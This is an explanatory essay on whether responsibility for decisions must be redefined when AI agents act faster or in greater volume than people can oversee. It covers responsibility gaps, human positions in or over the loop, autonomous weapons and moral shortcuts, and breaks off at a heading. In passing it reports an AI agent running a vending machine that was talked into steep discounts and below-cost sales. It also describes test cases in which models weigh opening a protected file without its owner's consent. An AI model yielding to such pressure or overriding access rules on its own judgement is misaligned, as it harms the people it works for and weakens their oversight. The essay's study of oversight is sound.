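# Does Responsible Decision-Making Need a New Definition When AI Outpaces Human Thought?

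## What responsible decision-making requires, and how machine speed and scale strain it

People usually call a decision responsible when someone could weigh the reasons for it, could have decided otherwise, and can justify it when others ask. Moral philosophers have long argued over exactly what this requires, and lawyers and engineers rely on some version of the idea when they ask who must answer for an accident. Artificial intelligence (AI) makes these conditions harder to meet because AI systems now act faster than people can react, and in greater numbers than people can follow case by case. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that people could lose control of their machines because humans act too slowly. Scholars disagree about whether to redefine responsibility or find better ways to meet the existing definition.

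Much of the pressure comes from AI agents, which plan and take a series of actions towards a goal without a person approving each one. People already use these agents widely to write software, conduct business and automate personal tasks (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026, *Regulating AI Agents*).

### What counts as a responsible decision

The word "responsible" has several uses. To say that a rich country has a responsibility to help a poor one is to state an obligation. To say that a toddler was responsible for a broken vase may mean only that the toddler caused the break. The debate about AI mostly concerns a third use, the relation between a person and an act that makes it proper for others to hold that person accountable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* distinguishes this relation from mere causation with the example of a person who flips a switch and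 sets off an explosion. If the person had no reason to expect an explosion, they still caused it, but it is doubtful that they deserve blame.

Aristotle took a decision to be a kind of desire that results from deliberation, or weighing reasons for and against an action before taking it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He thought praise and blame were appropriate only if the action originated in the agent and the agent was aware of what they were doing. Philosophers now call these requirements the control condition and the epistemic, or knowledge, condition. According to the encyclopedia's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), they usually regard each as necessary for moral responsibility and the two together as sufficient.

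The nature of control is less settled. In 1969 Harry Frankfurt constructed a case, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, against the idea that control requires being able to do otherwise. Jones is considering an action that Black wants him to take. Black is ready to interfere with Jones's thinking at the first sign of refusal, but Jones acts of his own accord. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems responsible. Critics reply that Black could hardly be certain in advance of what Jones would do. Building on such cases, John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argued in 1998 that responsibility depends on whether the process that produces an action is the person's own and responds to reasons. Someone under hypnosis fails this test because they would behave the same way whatever reasons there were. Sensitivity to reasons is therefore either a further condition or, on Fischer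 and Ravizza's view, the better account of control itself. A person watching a machine that she cannot stop in time also lacks an alternative, but unlike Jones she is not performing the act for her own reasons, so Frankfurt's case does not by itself show that she is responsible.

A last condition is being able to answer to other people for one's actions. R. Jay Wallace argues that it is reasonable to hold someone accountable only if they can take part in an exchange of criticism and justification. Michael McKenna describes this exchange as a conversation in which a person acts, others respond, for instance with blame, and the person then accounts for the act or apologises for it.

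People are answerable for an act when others can fairly ask them for the reasons that justify it. (Some philosophers define answerability more narrowly; David Shoemaker, for example, ties it to the agent's evaluative judgements.) Someone can be answerable without being blameworthy, that is, without deserving blame. A surgeon whose patient dies after a well-judged operation owes the family an explanation, but she deserves no blame if the explanation is good.

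### The responsibility gap

A responsibility gap is a harm caused by a machine for which no person had enough control or knowledge to bear responsibility. The term comes from *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004), which starts from the ordinary division of responsibility between maker and user. If a candle burns down a house while the owner is using it normally, the owner is responsible for the fire. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because people don't expect candles to explode. Control passes from maker to user through the operating manual, which is often unwritten, and responsibility passes with it.

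Learning machines disrupt this arrangement. Matthias imagines an office-tower lift that adjusts itself to traffic patterns to shorten waiting times. One day it strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed business meeting causes considerable financial damage. The manufacturer can reply that the lift had altered its own settings since leaving the factory, so nobody at the firm could have predicted or prevented that wait. The wait was also not a defect in the usual sense, because a system that learns by trial and error must make some errors. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he thinks unrealistic, or face harms for which it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible.

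Matthias concedes that the manufacturer might still be responsible for selling such lifts without properly advertising their dangers. The responsibility gap therefore covers the half-hour wait, but not everything that led up to it.

Although Matthias is mainly concerned with learning, he also discusses speed. He argues that a person cannot supervise a machine in real time if it processes too quickly and handles too many variables at once, as do the controller for sixteen lifts in a ninety-floor building and the computer of a nuclear power plant. He also argues that putting an expert beside every machine would not solve the problem. His example is a system that diagnoses lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist, which nobody would need if an expert were available to check each diagnosis.

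### Speed, volume and accumulation

Matthias mentions speed and the number of variables in one breath, but machines strain human responsibility in ways that it pays to separate.

A machine can finish acting before anyone can react. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) gives the example of a car that brakes by itself in an emergency, too fast for the driver to correct it. The problem is the difference between the machine's pace and the person's, so a slow machine can cause it too. Radio signals take twenty minutes to travel from Earth to Mars, and Matthias would not hold a technician responsible for losing a remotely steered vehicle in a sandstorm with that delay. This mismatch removes control at the moment of action, but it limits knowledge much less, since investigators can spend weeks studying a single braking manoeuvre.

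In other cases, a person could follow each act, but there are too many to follow them all. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, describe a "Secretary Agent" that manages the correspondence of the head of a research group. It sorts messages, drafts replies, schedules meetings and declines low-priority requests, handling dozens of items an hour. The group head could read any one item before it went out, but if she read them all, she would be back to managing the correspondence herself.

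A much larger case comes from mathematics. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), about 10,000 agents solved a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow in September 2026, some 88 hours after the company launched the first agents. That is at most about 880,000 agent-hours, because OpenAI moved agents over from other problems during the work, so not all 10,000 can have worked on this one throughout. If each agent-hour took an hour to review, one person working 2,000 hours a year would need up to about 440 years.

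The rate is only an assumption, and the time needed depends heavily on what the reviewer reads. The agents sent 2.7 million messages during the work, which would take one person about 22 working years to review at one a minute. They also produced some 130 billion tokens, the words and word fragments in which language models write. Reading all of that would take more than 3,000 working years, at three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute.

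Nobody had to do so, because OpenAI used another model to translate the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. Formalising and verifying the proof took a further 17 hours. People also steered the work at the group level, giving different groups different versions of the problem and passing useful insights between them. The example therefore shows how large the volume can be, but not that the volume did any harm. Mathematics is unusual in that people can check the result without following the work behind it, whereas no such test exists for a declined meeting or a refused loan.

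Harm can also build up from acts that each look innocent. Baum and colleagues describe streams of low-stakes "micro-actions" whose combined consequences may be severe and become clear only afterwards. Suppose the Secretary Agent declines slightly more requests from students than from journalists. Each refusal has a sensible explanation, but after a year the students have lost touch with their supervisor. Extra reviewers would not help much if each of them judged messages one at a time, because they would have to compare messages to find a reason to object.

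The office vending machine that Anthropic had its model Claude run is a real but less clear-cut case. Gardhouse and colleagues report that the agent found suitable suppliers and adjusted its stock to what employees liked, but had lost money by the end of the month. It had sold novelty metal cubes below cost and given steep discounts to employees who asked. They stress that the failure was not a single wrong output. A reviewer with a list of costs could still have caught the first underpriced cube, but it would have been harder to see from one sale how employees were exploiting the agent's pricing.

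Philosophers faced a version of this problem long before AI. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses Christopher Kutz's example of the Allied bombing of Dresden, which involved far more aircraft than were needed to destroy the city, so each pilot could plausibly say that his own bombs made no difference. Kutz proposes looking at the pilots' overlapping intentions in joining the raid rather than at each pilot's causal contribution. This approach does not work well for a single AI agent making thousands of small choices, because there is no group of people behind the individual choices. That leaves the conduct of whoever deployed the agent to examine.

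### In, on and over the loop

Engineers and lawyers describe a person's place in an automated process in relation to a "loop", the cycle in which a system observes, decides and acts. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) gives an early set of definitions for weapons. With a human in the loop, a weapon can select targets and deliver force only on a human command. With a human on the loop, it can do so by itself, but an operator oversees it and can override its actions. With a human out of the loop, it needs no human input. Later writers add a person over the loop, who sets goals and limits and reviews results without watching each act. Usage varies widely, as Singh and Szajnfarber (2025) complain in *Preposition Salad*.

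Baum and Laux replace the spatial picture with a causal test. They ask whether the system would produce its output if the person did nothing. If it would not, the person is a "gate" and is in the loop. If it would, but the person can stop or change the result, the person is a "switch" and is on the loop. On a well-known scale of automation, a computer that acts once a human approves is just one level below a computer that gives the human a limited time to veto. Baum and Laux consider this a difference in kind, because only the second computer acts when the human does nothing.

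The same driver can hold several positions at once. In Baum and Laux's example, the driver is in the loop when the car asks for confirmation before changing lanes, and on the loop when it picks its own route unless the driver overrides it. In an emergency, the car brakes before the driver can do anything, but a driver who can adjust the brakes' sensitivity beforehand has still shaped what the car may do. Baum and Laux call this an "anticipatory" way of being on the loop; others would say that the driver is over the loop.

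None of these positions handles every strain equally well. A gate handles speed by making the machine wait, which gives up the speed. It handles volume badly, because people who must approve a great many outputs often approve them unread, and *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) does not count a gate that people pass routinely as oversight. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) recommends a human in the loop where long periods separate decisions, and a human on the loop where people may not decide fast enough. A human on the loop does not have to match the machine's pace, but must notice trouble and intervene before the harm is done. Human Rights Watch applied this reasoning in 2012 when it treated weapons under very limited supervision as effectively out-of-the-loop weapons. The overseer may also become what *AI Agents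 Under EU Law* (2026), following the legal scholar Fink, calls a "liability sponge", a person who absorbs responsibility for failures that they could not realistically have prevented.

Work over the loop is already common among developers who use software agents. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a qualitative study of such developers, found that their oversight began before they typed a first instruction and that they revised plans with the agent before it started on the task. Some did so expressly to prevent mistakes they had seen before.

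### What a redefinition would change

Calls to redefine responsible decision-making vary, and the most radical would change what responsibility is. Moritz Schlick, for example, argued in 1930 that asking who is responsible is only asking where punishment or reward would have the desired effect on future conduct. On that view, a company is responsible for what its agents do if sanctions would make it more careful, whatever anyone knew or controlled at the time, so machine speed is no obstacle to holding it responsible. But critics object that such views, which consider only good consequences, can justify blaming people whom everyone knows to be innocent.

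A more modest reform would keep the meaning of responsibility but change the conditions for holding someone responsible. Philosophers called attributionists already argue that people can be blamed for things outside their control if those things reflect their judgements or attitudes. An attributionist could blame a manager whose indifference to customers shows in how he set up an AI agent, even though he could not have stopped the act that hurt them.

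Another option is to keep the same conditions but change when they are met and by whom. Baum and colleagues propose that the person who deploys an agent should set its rules, its values and the conditions for referring matters back to her, let it work, and then inspect the results and revise the rules. The head of the research group would weigh her reasons before the agent opened its first message. She would still need control, knowledge and a justification, but for the instructions rather than for each reply.

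However, their proposal goes partly beyond this last reading. They add that the person who deploys the agent must answer for the harm it does regardless of fault, because she could have taken precautions earlier. This duty changes the conditions for answerability, though not obviously those for blame.

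## The argument that the usual idea of responsibility assumes human pace

Anyone who wants to change the standard for responsible decisions first has to show that the existing one breaks down. The argument from human pace tries to do so in four steps:

1. A decision is responsible only if there is someone who could weigh the particular act, could stop it, and can explain it.
2. Weighing, stopping and explaining an act all take a person time.
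3. Machines act so fast, or so often, that nobody has that time for each act.
4. Therefore either the standard must change, or much of what machines do will fail to meet it.

The last step allows opposite conclusions. One person may rewrite the standard so that fast machines can meet it, while another may keep the standard and conclude that nobody should use such machines for serious matters. Matthias presents the same kind of choice, between giving up learning machines and accepting harms for which nobody is responsible.

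Rival positions accept much of this argument but dispute different parts of it. Some philosophers deny step 2, because experts often act well without stopping to think. Others would keep certain decisions at human pace, and they deny that step 3 is inevitable, since people can make a machine wait. Some would settle reasons and limits before the machine acts, and others would judge its whole record. Both groups reject step 1, because they do not think anyone has to weigh the particular act. Those who would let machines weigh and give reasons themselves deny that the time in step 2 has to be a person's.

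One can share the worry about speed and still reject the conclusion. Rivelli (2025), in *AIMED*, fears that crises will move faster than institutions can deliberate about them. He proposes letting language models look for options but never justify one. A model helps experts draft a step-by-step procedure, a committee debates the draft without AI, and only the approved procedure goes into use. People then spend their time on the procedure rather than on each act it governs. But the committee would still work at human speed, so faster drafting might only lengthen its queue.

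### Wiener's version

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) began by arguing against the common belief that machines can produce only what people have put into them, and that people can therefore always step in and change a machine's course. He pointed to the draughts-playing programs of his day, which could beat their own programmer after ten to twenty hours of play.

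Wiener granted that people might eventually understand any machine they build, but he worried that they might do so only after it had finished its task, perhaps years or generations later. People could still criticise what it had done, but too late to prevent it. He compared this to a driver whose car hits a wall before he can react to seeing it.

Wiener argued that control can fail through lack of information as well as slow reactions. A patient with ataxia may have sound muscles and motor nerves but be unable to stand up because he cannot sense his body's position. Wiener thought this could disable a person as thoroughly as paralysis. Likewise, someone in charge of a fast machine may have a working off switch but not know when to use it until too late. "Could stop it" in step 1 therefore requires knowing in time when to stop the machine, as well as having a means of stopping it, such as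 an emergency button.

Wiener's example of a bottle factory shows that a machine need not be especially quick to do harm before its owner intervenes. The owner programs the factory for maximum output, and the unsold stock bankrupts him before he learns that he should have halted production six months earlier. He had ample time to reconsider, but nothing alerted him that he needed to.

Wiener then generalised the point, writing that the same sort of trouble arises whenever two controllers act together on very different time scales, whichever is faster. In his other example, scientists are the faster party. Fifty years in the development of science are like a day in a person's life, so an individual scientist sees only a small part of the process and can only partly check whether it serves the ends he cares about. If Wiener is right, machines did not create the problem, since people have always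 taken part in undertakings that moved faster or slower than they did. Others have still held them responsible for their share.

Wiener did not call for a new idea of responsibility either. He concluded that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, they had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. This standard is just as strict, but people have to meet it earlier. Wiener also saw that this might be hard. Engineers could not use real nuclear wars to train a machine to run one, because by the time there had been enough of them, humanity would probably have perished. They would have to use war games, and if the rules did not match what the country actually wanted, the machine might win on points even if the country did not survive.

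### Speed and moral restraint

Elke Schwarz of Queen Mary University of London applies Wiener's worry to weapons that use AI to select targets. In *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, she asks whether the people nominally in charge of such weapons can act as moral agents. She takes from Fischer and Ravizza the idea that responsible people must see themselves as moral agents, know enough about what they are doing, and own the process by which they decide. She describes three ways the weapons undermine these conditions.

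Part of the argument concerns how people reason. They think deliberately about important matters and automatically about routine ones, and when they think automatically they overlook doubt and missing evidence. Schwarz argues that the faster and more independent the system, the less likely people are to reason deliberately at all.

An operator also needs a mental model of the system to intervene sensibly. Building one takes experience, but engineers keep changing the system with software updates. Schwarz contrasts this with taking orders from a person. If a commander's order puts people with darker skin at greater risk, the operator may know enough about his background and prejudices to challenge it. She is unlikely to know a targeting program in that way. The machine can outpace her over months as well as seconds, because it may change before she has learned how the last version behaved.

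The third is simply lack of time. Schwarz points to the ship-defence systems Phalanx and SeaRAM, which complete their missions within a few seconds.

Schwarz doubts that people can keep morally meaningful control under these conditions, though she thinks the phrase still has value as a legal safeguard. She does not propose an easier standard. She fears that people who stop making hard decisions about killing will lose the ability to make them. This is a prediction rather than a finding. The numbered steps treat that ability as fixed, so that people only need enough time to use it. If Schwarz is right that it declines without use, giving the operator more time later would not be enough.

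In *Crimes of Dispassion*, Renic and Schwarz draw on the psychologist Herbert Kelman, who asked how ordinary people come to take part in mass killing and described three processes that weaken moral restraint. Authorisation lets people hand the moral question to a higher authority. Routinisation turns killing into a series of procedural tasks, with fewer moments at which anyone might object. Dehumanisation leads people to stop applying moral rules to the victims. Renic and Schwarz argue that autonomous weapons intensify all three. Operators defer to the computer as they might to a superior officer, the procedure leaves them no time to hesitate, and the system represents its targets as patterns in data.

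Their examples include the American "body count" in Vietnam, which rewarded soldiers for killing as many suspected enemies as possible, and the later drone programme. Barack Obama said he had to reform that programme to remind everyone involved that "this isn't target practice".

Defenders of autonomous weapons draw a different lesson from the same history. Ronald Arkin argues that engineers can build robots without the anger and frustration that drive soldiers to atrocities. Kevin Jon Heller adds that such weapons carry out targeting rules that people have written, rather than deciding anything themselves. Human judgement has a poor record in some respects. Renic and Schwarz themselves cite research that traces close to half of the civilian casualties caused by American forces in Afghanistan to human misidentification, though this does not show whether a machine would do better.

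Renic and Schwarz's historical cases are much stronger evidence that systematic killing corrodes moral judgement than that speed does. Soldiers in Vietnam and the British columns that cleared the countryside in the Second Boer War worked at human pace, and their restraint still collapsed. Renic and Schwarz accept that systematic killing is older than autonomous weapons, and argue that these weapons accelerate its worst features. Showing that pace matters separately would require comparing operators who do similar work at different speeds.

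### The duty to check a machine's reasons

Using a machine's advice responsibly also takes time. In *AI, Decisions, and the Reasons to Believe*, the philosopher Babushkina argues that anyone who relies on an AI system's output has a duty to evaluate it as a reason for acting. She imagines someone deciding whether to adopt an animal he cannot see. He has only the output of an image classifier, which gives a percentage for "dog". The classifier has a high reported success rate, but every wolf in its training pictures stood in snow. It therefore tells wolves from dogs by the background, and may well label a wolf on grass as a dog.

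Babushkina distinguishes being responsible *for* a decision from being responsible *in* making it. A father who brings the animal home and says he will take the blame if it bites has accepted responsibility for the decision, but he has not been responsible in making it, because he did nothing to find out whether the animal was a wolf.

This duty would support the argument from human pace if it applied afresh to each output, since checking every output would use up much of the time the machine had saved. But the father does best to ask what he needs to know about how the classifier works before he can trust its classifications. He can answer that once for many animals, as long as later pictures resemble the ones on which the classifier has proved reliable. Babushkina is stricter, and holds that a belief based on such an output, when correct, is correct largely by luck. That seems too harsh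 on a system that people have tested in varied conditions, because patients trust blood tests on much the same grounds.

She also denies that AI exempts its users from responsibility. Unlike a gun to the head or a hurricane, she writes, AI leaves the user free and able to seek more information. If the output is not a good enough reason to act, he should hold off, look for confirmation, or accept that he is taking a moral risk. The father can wait another day, but the argument from human pace depends on the case of the ship's gun operator, who cannot.

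### Moral rules as shortcuts

Another version of the argument concerns the rules people use to judge conduct. Some moral rules may be shortcuts, fitted to what people can work out in the time they have. If so, they may not suit a mind that works much faster.

Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, defend one such account. They start from contractualism, the view that people should act on terms that everyone affected would agree to under fair conditions. Working out those terms for each case is slow, so people store the results as rules. For example, a town bans noise after 10 pm because most neighbours would agree to that. If everyone within earshot of a New Year's Eve party is happy for it to run late, someone who knows this could justify an exception, but a police officer who does not know it acts reasonably in enforcing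 the ban. On this account, the officer needs the rule partly because she cannot ask all the neighbours.

Levine and colleagues tested the trade-off on language models with 240 cases that an AI agent might meet, such as whether to open a protected file when its owner, a research collaborator, can't be reached. In half of the cases, following the usual rule gave the right answer. In the others, breaking it would have benefited everyone. Models told to apply rules used little computation but did badly on the hard cases. Models told to simulate a negotiation between the people affected got nearly everything right but used the most computation. Models told to choose a method to suit the case used an intermediate amount of computation and tended to be accurate.

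The near-perfect score for negotiation is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers defined the correct answers using the same contractualist ideal that the negotiation imitates. But the experiment does show that the same model can give different moral answers depending on how much computation it uses.

Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, model the trade-off mathematically. Breadth, *b*, is the number of parties and relationships that a decision-maker distinguishes, and depth, *H*, is the number of steps ahead that it follows the consequences. In their simplified model, a decision requires α*b* + β*bH*<sup>*p*</sup> units of resources, where α and β are positive constants and *p* is at least 1. If the available resources are fixed and fairly large, the greatest possible depth is roughly proportional to 1/*b*<sup>1/*p*</sup>. If *p* is 1, a decision-maker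 that doubles its breadth can look only about half as far ahead.

They read ethical theories as different ways of using this budget. Utilitarians, for example, count as many people as possible, while virtue ethicists rely on trained dispositions, which suit quick action because they need no calculation at the time. Kanwal and colleagues call these descriptions caricatures, and followers of either theory would say they hold it because it is true, not because it uses little of the budget.

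A toy example shows how looking further ahead can change a decision. A moderator wants to calm an online network of two extremists, two moderates and one person who connects them. She can sanction only the extremists, or the connector as well. Two steps ahead, sanctioning all three scores better (−0.088 against −0.297, where zero means no polarisation). Ten steps ahead, it scores worse (−0.715 against −0.581), because resentment has had time to build. An AI system that learned from the judgements of people who look two steps ahead would learn to sanction the connector. Kanwal and colleagues therefore warn that a machine that copies human judgements may also copy human limits.

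Faster minds also have limits, however. Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, explains why using the example of a salad bar. Sun-dried tomatoes and pineapple may each taste good but be horrible together, so the only sure way to find the best salad is to consider every combination. Thirty ingredients allow more than a billion salads, and someone who could imagine one per second would need about 34 years. At a billion salads per second, sixty ingredients would still take about 37 years (Stenseke's text mistakenly gives 37 billion), so thinking a billion times faster makes room for only thirty more ingredients in roughly the same time.

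Moral choices can have the same structure when the effects of several actions depend on one another. Stenseke surveys results on planning, inferring causes, predicting other agents and applying logical rules, and finds that most of the problems that ethical theories pose are intractable, meaning that the work needed grows faster than any fixed power of the size of the problem. Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible. Many of the results concern the worst case, and many rest on the widely believed but unproved conjecture that computers cannot quickly solve every problem whose answers they can quickly check. Stenseke concedes that the results may have little bearing on a particular system, such as a self-driving car. Still, they count against the idea that a fast enough machine could do without moral shortcuts, though it would need different ones or use them less often.

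Stenseke then proposes a "Moral Tractability Thesis", which holds, among other things, that a moral theory meant to guide action should set only problems that the agent can solve with the time, memory and knowledge available. The thesis also includes a test for blame, under which someone who acted wrongly may have an excuse if she lacked one of these resources, but probably not otherwise.

Under this test, an operator with two seconds to decide can plead lack of time, but a company whose system can run through thousands of possible outcomes in those two seconds cannot plead the same for its system. One would not expect this result from the argument from human pace. The cognitive argument therefore gives some reason to hold fast machines to a higher standard, and no reason to lower it.

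Some rules remain useful however fast machines become, because they serve people who think at the usual speed. Levine and colleagues note that lawmakers want rules simple enough for people to communicate and plan around. The neighbours of a very clever machine may prefer that it keep to the 10 pm rule, even when it has correctly worked out that they would agree to an exception, because they want to know in advance when they will be able to sleep.

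### Whether each act needs its own decision

Step 1 requires that someone be able to weigh the particular act. The head of the research group could weigh any one of her Secretary Agent's replies, though not all of them, so a high volume of replies does not by itself violate the standard as step 1 states it.

Defenders of the argument can repair it with Wiener's point about information. She could have stopped the harmful reply only if she had received a warning that identified it. She resembles the patient with ataxia unless she has a reliable warning, which would let her control thousands of messages that she never reads. This narrows the problem from attending to every act to finding the ones that need attention.

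People also probably do not ordinarily weigh acts one by one. A tenant who sets up a standing order for her rent has decided to make every payment, though she thinks about none of them when it leaves her account. Her original reasons apply to each payment because the payments are alike, until something relevant changes, such as the landlord selling the flat. A general decision can therefore replace many particular ones as long as the cases do not differ in ways the person deciding failed to foresee.

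Some acts do seem to need their own reason because of what is owed to the person affected. Renic and Schwarz object to autonomous weapons partly because they think it wrong to kill someone through a process that cannot take account of everything relevant to whether that person is a legitimate target. Being right nineteen times out of twenty may be a good reason to buy a system, but it does not justify the twentieth killing to the victim's family. Someone refused a bank loan could make a similar complaint, though with less at stake. The argument from human pace has more force in these cases than it has for rent payments or the wording of routine emails.

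### Who took the time away

The lack of time often results from how people have chosen to use machines, though step 3 treats it as a fact about the machines themselves. Wiener's factory owner did not need a new theory of responsibility, because a stock report would have solved his problem. Schwarz's operators have only seconds to decide partly because armed forces have made speed a design goal. Where people could have built in a pause, a warning or a limit on the number of actions, the lack of time excuses the person at the screen but not those who designed her job. Philosophers call this derivative responsibility. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid a crash, but he is responsible for it because he chose to drink and drive.

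Some decisions have to be fast however the system is designed. If a child runs into the road, the car must brake at once or hit her. A slower system would give the driver no more freedom to deliberate, and it would be worse for the child. When the haste comes from competition, it is partly a matter of choice. A navy that makes its weapons wait for a person may lose to one that does not, so no navy may be able to accept the delay alone, even if all of them would be better off with it. How much of step 3 is unavoidable therefore depends on whether governments can agree to require such delays.

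The argument is hardest to answer when a decision must be made quickly and the right choice depends on facts nobody could have known beforehand. Suppose a ship's defensive gun has a few seconds to distinguish a missile from an airliner. Nobody could have told the gun in advance which one would approach, and waiting for the captain may mean losing the ship. Even then, people chose to switch the gun to automatic and to sail where airliners fly.

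## The argument that responsibility never depended on slow deliberation

A nurse who sees a patient choking starts to help before she has considered whether she should. Nobody thinks acting so quickly makes her less responsible, and if she hurts the patient through carelessness, her colleagues can still ask her to account for it. The ordinary idea of responsibility therefore seems to cover fast action already. Its defenders reject the second step of the argument from human pace, which says that weighing reasons has to take time. They add that an earlier choice often makes people answerable for events they could no longer control.

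### Acting for reasons without deliberating

Ryle (1949), in *The Concept of Mind*, attacked the view that to act intelligently, a person must first consider a rule and then apply it. On this view, a chef has to recite the recipe to himself before he can cook. Ryle's main objection is that this leads to a regress. Considering a rule is itself something people do well or badly. If every intelligent act needed an earlier intelligent act of considering a rule, that earlier act would need one too, and nobody could ever begin.

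Suppose a man is about to swim out to someone who is drowning. He knows thousands of maxims, including cooking recipes, and has to recall the relevant one. If that takes further reflection on how to reflect, he will never reach the water. He must then see how the maxim applies to this current and this swimmer, which he cannot learn from any general rule. As Ryle remarks, a soldier does not become a shrewd general just by accepting Clausewitz's strategic principles.

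Most philosophers seem to think that Carl Ginet answered Ryle in 1975, according to Brian Weatherson's *Intellectual Skill and the Rylean Regress* (2016). Ginet pointed out that someone leaving a room shows that he knows how the doorknob works by turning it, without putting this knowledge into words even in his head. Skill could then be knowledge of facts without starting a regress. In the published version (2017), Weatherson denies that skill is the same as knowledge, because people can have either without the other. The dispute matters little for responsibility, since Ginet escapes the regress by agreeing with Ryle that an intelligent act needs no earlier act of thought.

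Ryle accepted that people often plan, and that a chess player may need time to think before a move. His regress argument refutes the claim that every intelligent act needs prior thought, but some kinds of act may still need it. Someone could accept the argument and still say that nobody should order a killing without deliberating.

Theories of what it is to act for a reason may face a similar regress. Christine Korsgaard holds that a person acts for a reason only if she recognises some consideration as a reason and this recognition moves her to act. McAninch (2013) explains that such views are appealing partly because they seem able to explain how people can be answerable for what they do. But recognising a reason also seems to be something a person does for a reason, and she would then have to recognise that reason too.

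Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder argue that deliberating is itself something people do voluntarily and for reasons, for example because a purchase is large. If people could act for a reason only after deliberating, they would first have to deliberate about whether to deliberate, and so on without end. Arpaly and Schroeder conclude that people must be able to think and act for reasons through processes that they neither choose nor deliberate about. They also reject the weaker requirement that the person could have deliberated. If they are right, someone can act for good reasons in an emergency that left her no chance to weigh them.

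Arpaly's best-known example is Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery. Huck believes he ought to turn Jim in, but when he gets the chance he can't bring himself to do it. Huck would call this weakness, but Arpaly thinks he deserves praise because he is moved by having come to see Jim as a fellow human being, which is a good reason to act even though Huck could not have stated it.

Peter Railton also raises the regress, and argues that skilled people respond to reasons fluently. A good teacher, for instance, slows down when the class looks lost and leaves out a joke that would hurt someone, without deciding to do either. On this kind of view, skill is partly sensitivity to the reasons that keep coming up in one line of work, so a skilled person does not have to search for them each time.

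### What fire commanders do in under a minute

Psychologists have studied how experts decide under such pressure. Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988), in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, interviewed 26 American fire officers, with an average of 23 years' experience, about 32 difficult incidents. Each officer first told the whole story. The interviewers then went back over it along a timeline and asked what he had noticed at each point, what else he might have done, and why he had acted as he did. The interviews produced 156 decision points, about five per incident.

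The officers estimated that they made 132 of these decisions in under a minute, many in less than thirty seconds. In 127 cases they recognised the situation as similar to others they had met, and knew from experience what to do. They deliberately compared options in only 18. The researchers had expected to hear about hard choices, but the officers rarely felt that they had made a choice.

The commanders could still think when the usual response did not fit. In one case, a semi-conscious woman was hanging from the supports of a road sign after jumping from a highway overpass. The commander pictured his crew fitting the standard harness and saw that turning her round to attach it would endanger her and the crew. He rejected a standard strap because it had the same drawback, and could not think of a simple enough way to adapt it. He then remembered the belt that firefighters use to clip themselves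 to ladders, which can fasten from behind. He considered these four options one at a time in less than a minute, without comparing any of them with each other.

Klein and colleagues relied on the officers' memories, and 13 of the incidents were more than a year old. The researchers counted a decision point wherever another course of action had been available, but the officers usually could not name one, so the interviewers asked what a foolish novice might have done or suggested an alternative themselves. The researchers did not formally check whether different coders would classify the answers alike, or test whether the decisions were right. The woman on the sign, for example, slipped through the ladder belt, which was too big for her, and fell into the arms of a crew below.

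Recognition is also of little use to someone who has seen nothing similar. Almost all the slow decisions came from a fire at an oil pumping station that took about a week to contain. The local firefighters had never dealt with anything like it, so they conferred at length and eventually brought in consultants.

Thirty seconds is a long time for a machine. The study suggests that people with long practice can take account of what matters in seconds, but it does not show that they can do so in milliseconds. It is also about people who give the orders themselves, whereas someone who supervises a machine has to recognise trouble in actions she did not start and whose pace she did not set.

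### Responsibility owed to an earlier choice

When a machine leaves no time even for recognition, defenders of the existing idea turn to derivative responsibility, which comes from an earlier choice. The drunk driver cannot react in time at midnight, but at eight o'clock he could have left his car keys at home, and he could foresee what driving drunk might lead to. If he had unknowingly drunk vodka that someone put in his orange juice, he would have been just as slow to brake, but there would be no earlier choice to blame him for.

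Someone who deploys a fast system can be in much the same position as the drunk driver. If the ship's captain knows that the defensive gun sometimes misidentifies airliners as missiles, he cannot excuse himself by saying that it fired before he could stop it, because he switched it to automatic for that speed.

The comparison gets weaker as the harm becomes harder to foresee. The philosopher Manuel Vargas imagines Jeff, who at fifteen makes himself into a jerk because jerks seem popular with girls. Years later, as a manager, he lays off employees with casual cruelty. He seems responsible for this cruelty, yet no fifteen-year-old could have foreseen those layoffs. John Martin Fischer and Neal Tognazzini reply that he could have foreseen that becoming a jerk would lead him to treat people badly, and that he did not need to foresee more detail than that.

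Whether a harm was foreseeable depends on how one describes it. Nobody at the company that made Matthias's lift could have foreseen the executive's half-hour wait, but anyone there could have foreseen that a lift learning by trial and error would sometimes keep people waiting far too long. Describing the harm in this more general way largely closes the responsibility gap.

Almost any harm is foreseeable if it is described vaguely enough. People can predict that a stepladder will eventually hurt someone, but that does not make the shop responsible for every fall. It seems sensible to ask whether the person could have foreseen the harm in enough detail to do something about it. The lift's makers could have set a maximum waiting time, but they would not have known what to do if they had known only that something might go wrong.

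The drunk driver has to look only a few hours ahead. A company may run an AI agent for months while its supplier updates the underlying model and customers find new ways to exploit it. Over time, the agent may do more and more that the company could not have foreseen at the start. The company may then be responsible for failing to check again, but only if it had some reason to think things had changed.

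Drunk driving is also wrong even when nobody gets hurt, whereas deploying a fast system often isn't. A carmaker that installs automatic emergency brakes can foresee that they will occasionally cause a rear-end collision, but may still install them because they prevent many worse ones. If it has tested them carefully, it owes an injured driver an explanation but deserves no blame. Derivative responsibility can therefore identify who must answer for a machine's act without finding anyone to blame. (Baum and colleagues go further and would make the deployer answer regardless of fault.)

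### Old problems in war

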